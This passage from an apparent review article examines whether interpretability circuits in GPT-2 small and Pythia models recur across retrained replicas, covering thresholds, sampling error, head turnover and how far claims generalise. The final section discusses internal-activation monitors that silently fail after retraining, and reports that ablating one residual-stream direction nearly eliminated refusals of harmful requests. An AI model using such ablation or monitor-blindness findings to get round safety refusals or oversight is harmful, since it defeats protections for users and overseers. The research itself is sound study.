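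These experiments show that different lists of connections are weak evidence of different mechanisms. They do not show that replicas share a core, because they varied the prompts and not the training seed. A better way to compare replicas is to search each one several times, keep the connections that appear in most searches, and compare the types of head they link.

### Near the threshold

The size of a circuit depends on a cut-off, which in ACDC is how much the predictions may change when the search removes a connection. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried the cut-offs just above and below the one they had chosen for each model, and the circuits became two to three times larger or smaller. A circuit twice the size of another may therefore reflect a slightly different cut-off. But the share of performance that carried over between frequency bands changed by at most 5.5 percentage points.

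Even with the same threshold for every model, a small change in the success rate of the best set of heads can change the circuit size.

This happened in the Stanford replica trained with seed 21. He and colleagues tested it on indirect-object identification at five checkpoints over the last 200,000 steps of training, using a threshold of 0.95:

| Training step | Success rate of the best pair | Circuit size |
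|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.958 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 0.937 | 3 |
| 300,000 | 0.944 | 3 |
| 350,000 | 0.940 | 3 |
| 400,000 | 0.963 | 2 |

Accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2% throughout. The success rate of the best pair of heads varied by only 2.6 percentage points, and two heads would have been enough every time at a threshold of 0.9. The search covered only the 14 heads that mattered most in the finished model, so a pair that included another head might have passed at one of the middle checkpoints.

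At the same threshold of 0.95, three of the finished replicas have a circuit size of two, and the other two have a size of three. This split does not show a lasting difference between seeds, because seed 21 belonged to both groups at different times.

These success rates are exact for the 2,048 prompt pairs used, but a new sample of that size would typically move them by about half a percentage point. Smaller samples are much less reliable. Suppose the best pair of heads in some replica has a true success rate of 0.895, so that it falls just short of a threshold of 0.9. On 100 random prompts, it will appear to pass if it succeeds at least 91 times. The probability of this is

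Σₖ₌₉₁¹⁰⁰ C(100, k) · 0.895ᵏ · 0.105¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.39

The expected number of successes is 89.5, with a standard deviation of about 3.1, so 91 is well within the usual range. A researcher would have a 39% chance of wrongly concluding that two heads are enough. That chance is still about 22% with 2,000 prompts and falls to 5% with about 10,000.

The risk is greater when several sets are close to the threshold, because only one has to appear to pass by chance. If there were three sets like this one and their errors were independent, at least one would appear to pass about 77% of the time. The real figure would usually be lower, because researchers test all the sets on the same prompts, which makes the errors correlated.

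He and colleagues simulated such near misses for the original GPT-2 small and the five replicas. They found an error rate of 38% with 100 prompts, which fits this calculation, and 16% with 2,000 prompts.

Measuring success on the same prompts used in the search adds a further bias, because the search partly selects sets that happen to suit those prompts. In their Pythia experiments, He and colleagues considered 855 claims that one head fewer would be enough, all false for every set their search had proposed. Success rates measured on the search's own 256 prompt pairs would have supported 151 of them.

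They propose a test that keeps sampling prompts until the evidence is strong enough to limit the error rate to a chosen level α. If the best set's true success rate exceeds the threshold τ by a small amount Δ, any such test needs on average at least about

2τ(1 − τ) · ln(1/α) / Δ²

interventions. With τ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, this is about 1,350 when the gap is two percentage points and 21,600 when it is half a point. Halving the gap makes the test four times as expensive.

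It took a median of 391 interventions to establish that two heads were enough in the replica with seed 81, whose best pair succeeds 97.5% of the time. It took 93,916 to establish that three were enough in the original, because its best set of three succeeds only 90.5% of the time. A study that gives every model the same 100 prompts will therefore be much more reliable for some models than for others. Publishing the best success rate for one, two and three heads, instead of only a circuit size, would show which results are close calls.

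### Turnover during training

Training can also replace the heads in a circuit after the model has learned the task. Tigges and colleagues followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. In Pythia-160m, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model could still identify the indirect object.

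To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues first traced the circuit at the end of training, using the same kind of path patching as Wang and colleagues. They then measured how much of each step the known types of head explained at earlier checkpoints:

1. For the final step, they divided the direct effect of the name mover and copy suppression heads on the logit difference by the direct effect of all heads.
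2. For the step before it, they divided the effect of the S-inhibition heads on the name movers by the effect of all the heads that feed the name movers.
3. For the first step, they divided the effect of the induction and duplicate-token heads on the S-inhibition heads by the effect of all the heads that feed those.

They classified the heads again at each checkpoint by what each head did, so a new name mover counted as soon as it passed the test, whatever its layer or head number. If some other type of head had taken over a step, the ratio for that step would have fallen.

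The ratios did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the first ratio was above 70% and the others were generally above 50%. This is good evidence that the main steps persisted, though at a ratio of 50%, heads outside the named types account for half of the effect. The test for name movers was also lenient, because a head had to copy the name in only 10% of cases. And we cannot tell from the ratios whether the balance between the name and position signals changed over time.

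Tigges and colleagues ran this test only for indirect-object identification, but they compared the components in the circuits at different checkpoints for all four of their tasks. Circuits were generally more stable in larger models and fluctuated more sharply in Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m. GPT-2 small is about the size of Pythia-160m, so its circuits may also have changed during training.

He et al. compared 161 pairs of successive Pythia-160m checkpoints, across four tasks and ten runs, where accuracy was at least 90% at both checkpoints and differed by less than two percentage points. At a threshold of 0.9, the smallest sufficient set they found changed in 83 pairs, and its size changed in 66. The head with the largest average effect changed in only 21, so the most important head was more stable than the exact membership of the set.

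The original Pythia-160m run changed most clearly on indirect-object identification. From step 20,000 onwards, its accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%, but the share of prompts in which the best single head switched the answer fell from as high as 93% to 29%, and the circuit size varied between one and five heads.

This one run covered most of the range found among the ten finished runs, whose best single heads succeeded on 24% to 99% of prompts. The finished models have different circuits, but those differences may not be lasting effects of the seed. Every run might pass through several arrangements, and they might have been at different points when training ended.

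The difference between the original GPT-2 small and the Stanford replicas is harder to attribute to variation within a single model. The original's best pair and the weakest replica's differ by 44 percentage points. That is far more than the 2.6 points by which seed 21's best pair varied late in training, and too much to be sampling error on 2,048 prompt pairs. Turnover could still explain the difference if the original's circuit was changing as much as Pythia's when OpenAI stopped training, but there is no evidence on whether it was.

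### A checklist for comparing replicas

A study that compares circuits across replicas should do the following:

1. Use the same search algorithm, ablation and score for every model, and test either whole components or individual connections throughout.
2. Use the same prompts for every model, and repeat the search on several samples of them.
3. Fix the threshold before looking at the results, and report how close the best sets came to it.
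4. Measure the final circuit on prompts that the search did not use, with enough of them to settle close calls.
5. Test several late checkpoints from each run, if they are available.
6. Report the spread within each model next to the difference between models, and say whether each seed selected the prompts or started a training run.

Suppose one replica's circuit has two to four heads, depending on the prompt sample and late checkpoint, and another's has three to four. If the finished models' circuits have two and four heads, that is weak evidence that retraining changed the circuit's size, because either replica could have had three or four heads on another sample or at another checkpoint. If the ranges are two to three and six to seven, retraining probably did change the size.

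For indirect-object identification, He and colleagues already meet several of these conditions. They used the same method and threshold for all six models, measured the results on a large separate sample, and published the success rates for sets of each size. They did not test a similar series of late checkpoints from the other four replicas, although Stanford has made these available.

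## How far a claim about one GPT-2 can be generalised

Measuring a circuit carefully doesn't establish which models the result applies to. Trott imagines reviewing a paper that reports two "noun phrase heads", 4.1 and 4.2, in the six-layer model Pythia-14m. If someone retrains that model with another seed, a reader shouldn't expect the noun phrase heads to be 4.1 and 4.2 again, because head numbers are arbitrary. But if we can learn nothing about other models from the paper, few people have a reason to read it.

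A published circuit could describe one set of weights, an algorithm that similar models also learn, or a collection of properties, only some of which generalise. Few researchers hold any of these views strictly, but the arguments are easier to assess separately.

### The circuit describes one set of weights

The argument for the narrowest view is:

1. A published circuit is a list of particular components, such as heads 7.9 and 8.6, and the connections between them.
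2. These components do not recur. In a retrained model, the heads with the same labels usually do something else.
3. A list of components that do not recur tells us nothing about other training runs.
4. So a circuit that nobody has looked for in other runs describes one set of weights, and may be an accident of that run.

Bali and colleagues come closest to this view, warning that circuits without such tests risk being "stochastic artifacts". They give the example of a model trained on data about a disease. Researchers who treat a circuit in that model as an account of the disease could be badly misled, because a second training run on the same data might produce a different circuit.

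The second premise is true but proves less than it seems to, because arbitrary labels would not recur even if training produced the same circuit every time. Every run that Fittschen and colleagues compared had induction heads, although the runs had none in common.

Someone who holds that a circuit describes only one model can reply that heads match imperfectly even when researchers ignore the labels, as Bali and colleagues found in the middle layers. This is a better argument, but it relies on attention patterns, which are indirect evidence of what a head does. Bali and colleagues conclude that the universality of heads is a matter of degree, which is a weaker claim.

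Which attention head ends up doing a particular job is probably an accident of training. Whether a retrained model has any head that does the job is a separate question, and nobody has checked this for most published circuits. The lack of testing justifies the warning against generalising from one model, but it is not evidence that the circuits themselves are accidental.

Some developers may only want to know how one model works, and could analyse the next model from scratch. Part of this analysis can be quick. A search by He and colleagues for the heads that carry the answer to one task took 6 to 26 seconds per Pythia-160m checkpoint on a laptop graphics processor, though it does not identify what those heads do. Trott argues that even if researchers could analyse every model automatically, they would still need a theory of how circuits correspond across models to compare the results.

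### The circuit describes an algorithm

A more ambitious view treats the particular heads as incidental:

1. What matters in a circuit is the job each component does and which other components it depends on, not which component does it.
2. Models with similar architectures and training data face the same problem, so training tends to lead them to the same solution.
3. Where researchers have looked, the jobs have stayed much the same while the heads doing them changed.
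4. So a circuit found in one model probably describes an algorithm that other models of its kind also learn.

Tigges and colleagues conclude that circuits in small, fully trained models can be informative about larger models and longer training runs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers look for the level of description that stays the same across conditions such as training seeds, because an explanation may hold at the level of the algorithm while individual components change.

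The second premise is doubtful, since models can perform equally well with different internal arrangements. He et al. trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a sequence of bits had an odd number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. At a threshold of 0.9, the smallest sufficient set had two hidden units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found something similar in Pythia-14m, using sentences with ambiguous words. The ability to interpret these words developed similarly in every seed, but the layer with the key attention heads varied markedly.

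Neither result proves that the algorithms differed, but both show that equal performance is poor evidence for a shared mechanism.

The evidence for the third premise comes largely from one family of models. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge this, and think harder tasks might permit a greater variety of algorithms. Even on indirect-object identification, some attention heads' roles differed between models. The circuits in larger Pythia models included duplicate-token heads, but the one in Pythia-160m did not. Copy suppression heads helped the Pythia models by lowering the logit of the wrong name, whereas in the original GPT-2 small they lower the logit of the right one. Nobody has published a map of the head types and their connections in the GPT-2 small replicas.

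Hu and colleagues recommend describing the algorithm more abstractly if its details turn out to vary. A defender could then say that "some component detects the repeated name" without specifying duplicate-token heads. This is reasonable up to a point, but "find the repeated name and output the other one" does little more than describe the task. A claim about the algorithm is informative only if a model could perform equally well without fitting it. The claim that S-inhibition heads pass on mainly the position of the repeated name meets this condition, because a replica could rely mainly on the name itself.

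### Some properties generalise and others do not

Trott's own position is more cautious:

1. Two circuits can be alike in one respect and different in another, for example in when they form but not in where.
2. Each kind of similarity may hold across a different range of models, depending on their architecture, training data and initial weights.
3. So a claim about a circuit should state which property generalises and to which models, and researchers should test it on a sample of those models.

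Previous-token heads formed at a consistent time in retrained Pythia models, but in varying layers. Trott suggests wording claims accordingly, for example that heads with a certain function emerged after 2 billion tokens in a named group of models, or that they were halfway through the layers.

The trouble with the third premise is that researchers may choose the property after seeing the results. Suppose they examine 20 independent properties, each of which is present in half of all training runs. The chance that at least one of them appears in all five of five replicas is

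1 − (1 − 0.5⁵)²⁰ ≈ 0.47

so they would have almost an even chance of finding an apparently universal property.

A researcher who picks the measure after seeing the results could also report either near-perfect agreement between copies of a model or none. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared sparse autoencoders across separately trained copies of Pythia-70m. By a standard measure of similarity, about 98% of the features in one copy's autoencoder had a counterpart in another's. But when McCann applied one copy's autoencoder to another copy's activations, it reconstructed them less accurately than predicting their average would have.

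Trott's approach therefore works only if researchers fix the property, the measure and the threshold in advance. McCann did this so that a failed claim could not be quietly replaced by a weaker one. One test required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of altering single components. The correlations between seeds of a small two-layer model were only 0.52 to 0.69, far below the threshold. But a threshold alone does not make a test meaningful. When McCann applied the same test within one model, it could not fail, because the prediction and the measurement were mathematically the same quantity.

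Before testing, He and colleagues recorded 224 claims about circuits in seven larger models, along with the thresholds, the candidate heads and the expected number of interventions. They tested 223 and confirmed 220. The other three tested claims concerned sets of heads so close to the threshold that 200,000 interventions could not settle which side they fell on.

Researchers can also test a pattern they noticed after the fact by predicting it in new models. Nobody predicted that the smallest sufficient set in every Stanford replica would include a head from layer 8, but a researcher could now predict this for five more replicas. If the sets were random pairs of heads from layers 7 to 10, the chance that all five would include a layer 8 head would again be about 1 in 60, but the researcher would not need to correct for having chosen the layer after seeing the results.

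### What five replicas can show

Suppose a share p of all runs of some recipe have a certain property. The probability that five independent runs all have it is p⁵. This is below 5% whenever p is less than

0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55

If all five replicas have the property, a researcher can conclude with 95% confidence that at least 55% of such training runs do. With one model, that lower bound is only 5%.

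| Runs tested, all with the property | Lower bound on the share of runs with it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

The best guess for p is higher than the lower bound. If every value of p seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next run will have the property is two in three after one positive result and six in seven after five. Background knowledge can raise these figures a lot. Induction heads, for example, have appeared in so many other models that nobody needs 59 replicas of GPT-2 small to be confident that the next one will have them.

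Five consistent results can mislead. In eight of the ten Pythia-160m runs, no single head is sufficient for indirect-object identification, but in the other two, one head is. Someone who tested five of the ten runs at random would have a 22% chance of drawing all five from those eight, and might then conclude that Pythia-160m always needs at least two heads.

A small change in the threshold can also weaken the result. Two heads suffice in all five Stanford replicas at a threshold of 0.9, but in only three of them at 0.95. The lower bound then drops from 55% to 19%, although the models and measurements are the same.

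These calculations apply only to runs of the same training recipe, so OpenAI's model cannot count as a sixth run of Stanford's recipe. A claim about training recipes in general would rest on the few that have been used for GPT-2 small, and nobody chose those at random. Trott notes that the available language models likewise reflect particular research and commercial interests and are not a representative sample of possible models.

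### One claim at three levels of generality

He and colleagues' result on indirect-object identification can support claims of very different scope.

| Scope | Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| One model | In the original, exchanging heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 at the last word switches the answer on more than 90% of prompts, and no smaller set does. | Interventions on the original, including every single head and every pair |
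| One recipe | Most GPT-2 small models trained with Stanford's recipe have some pair of heads that switches the answer on more than 90% of prompts. | The same test on several independent runs, with the threshold fixed in advance |
| Models of this kind | Language models with attention heads use some heads to detect the repeated name, others to steer attention away from it, and others to copy the remaining name. | Tests of head types and their connections across seeds, recipes and architectures |

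The claim about one model is exact for the prompts that He and colleagues used, but extending it to other prompts is already a generalisation. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) argues that a circuit depends on both the model and the procedure used to find it. Even the narrowest claim should therefore include the prompts and the method.

The claim held in all five models trained with Stanford's recipe, which gives a lower bound of 55%, just enough to say "most". The same claim about every model with GPT-2 small's architecture would be false, because no pair of heads is sufficient in the original GPT-2 small. "Three or fewer heads" would cover all six models, but it is less informative, and the search found no set that small in one of the ten Pythia-160m runs.

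Each Stanford replica has only one sufficient pair of heads, and it is a different pair in each replica. The general claim is therefore true only if it is worded as "every replica has some pair that works". Anyone who copies a list of head numbers from one paper to another is in effect claiming that the same pair works in every replica, which is false.

The broadest claim goes well beyond the interchange test, which does not cover how a model detects the repeated name. Path patching in GPT-2 and Pythia models gives the claim some support, but Pythia-160m lacks duplicate-token heads, so the claim must allow for more than one way of detecting repetition. Tracing the full circuit in the five replicas would test whether the claim holds for models with GPT-2 small's architecture but different weights. Extending it to "language models" in general would also require testing other architectures and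 training recipes.

### Monitoring a retrained model

Bali and colleagues describe the reproducibility of circuits as a prerequisite for scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems whose work people cannot easily check for themselves. They also connect it with white-box monitoring, which uses a model's internal activity as well as its output. They do not discuss a particular monitor, but developers of one that reads particular heads would need to relocate it after retraining the model. A monitor attached to head 8.6 because that is an S-inhibition head in the original would probably read something unrelated in a replica, and its developers might not notice.

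Moving a monitor to a retrained model may be easy if the feature it detects still exists there. McCann found that the internal activations of separately trained Pythia-70m models differ mainly by a rotation. The rotation appears to be random, so it has to be measured for each pair of models, but one batch of activations was enough to estimate it. After the rotation, an autoencoder from one model worked almost as well on another model as one trained there, and the share of variance it explained was at most 0.025 lower. McCann tested this on only nine Pythia-70m models and some very small ones, and it may not work as well on other models. A rotation also can't help if the new model lacks the feature.

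A general claim can hold across models even when the location differs. When He and colleagues removed a single direction from the residual stream in each of five instruction-tuned models, refusal rates for harmful requests fell from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%. They had to find the direction separately in each model, and it came from layers ranging from 13 to 19. These were different models, not retrainings of one, so they do not show how much the location would vary with the seed.

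Developers often continue training an existing model instead of starting again, and a monitor may then stay valid for longer. When Fittschen and colleagues started models from a trained parent, the parent's induction heads stayed in place. But head 4.6 in Pythia-160m stopped being a name mover partway through a single training run, although the model could still do the task. Checking the model's accuracy would not have revealed this change, so after an update developers would have to test the monitored heads directly.
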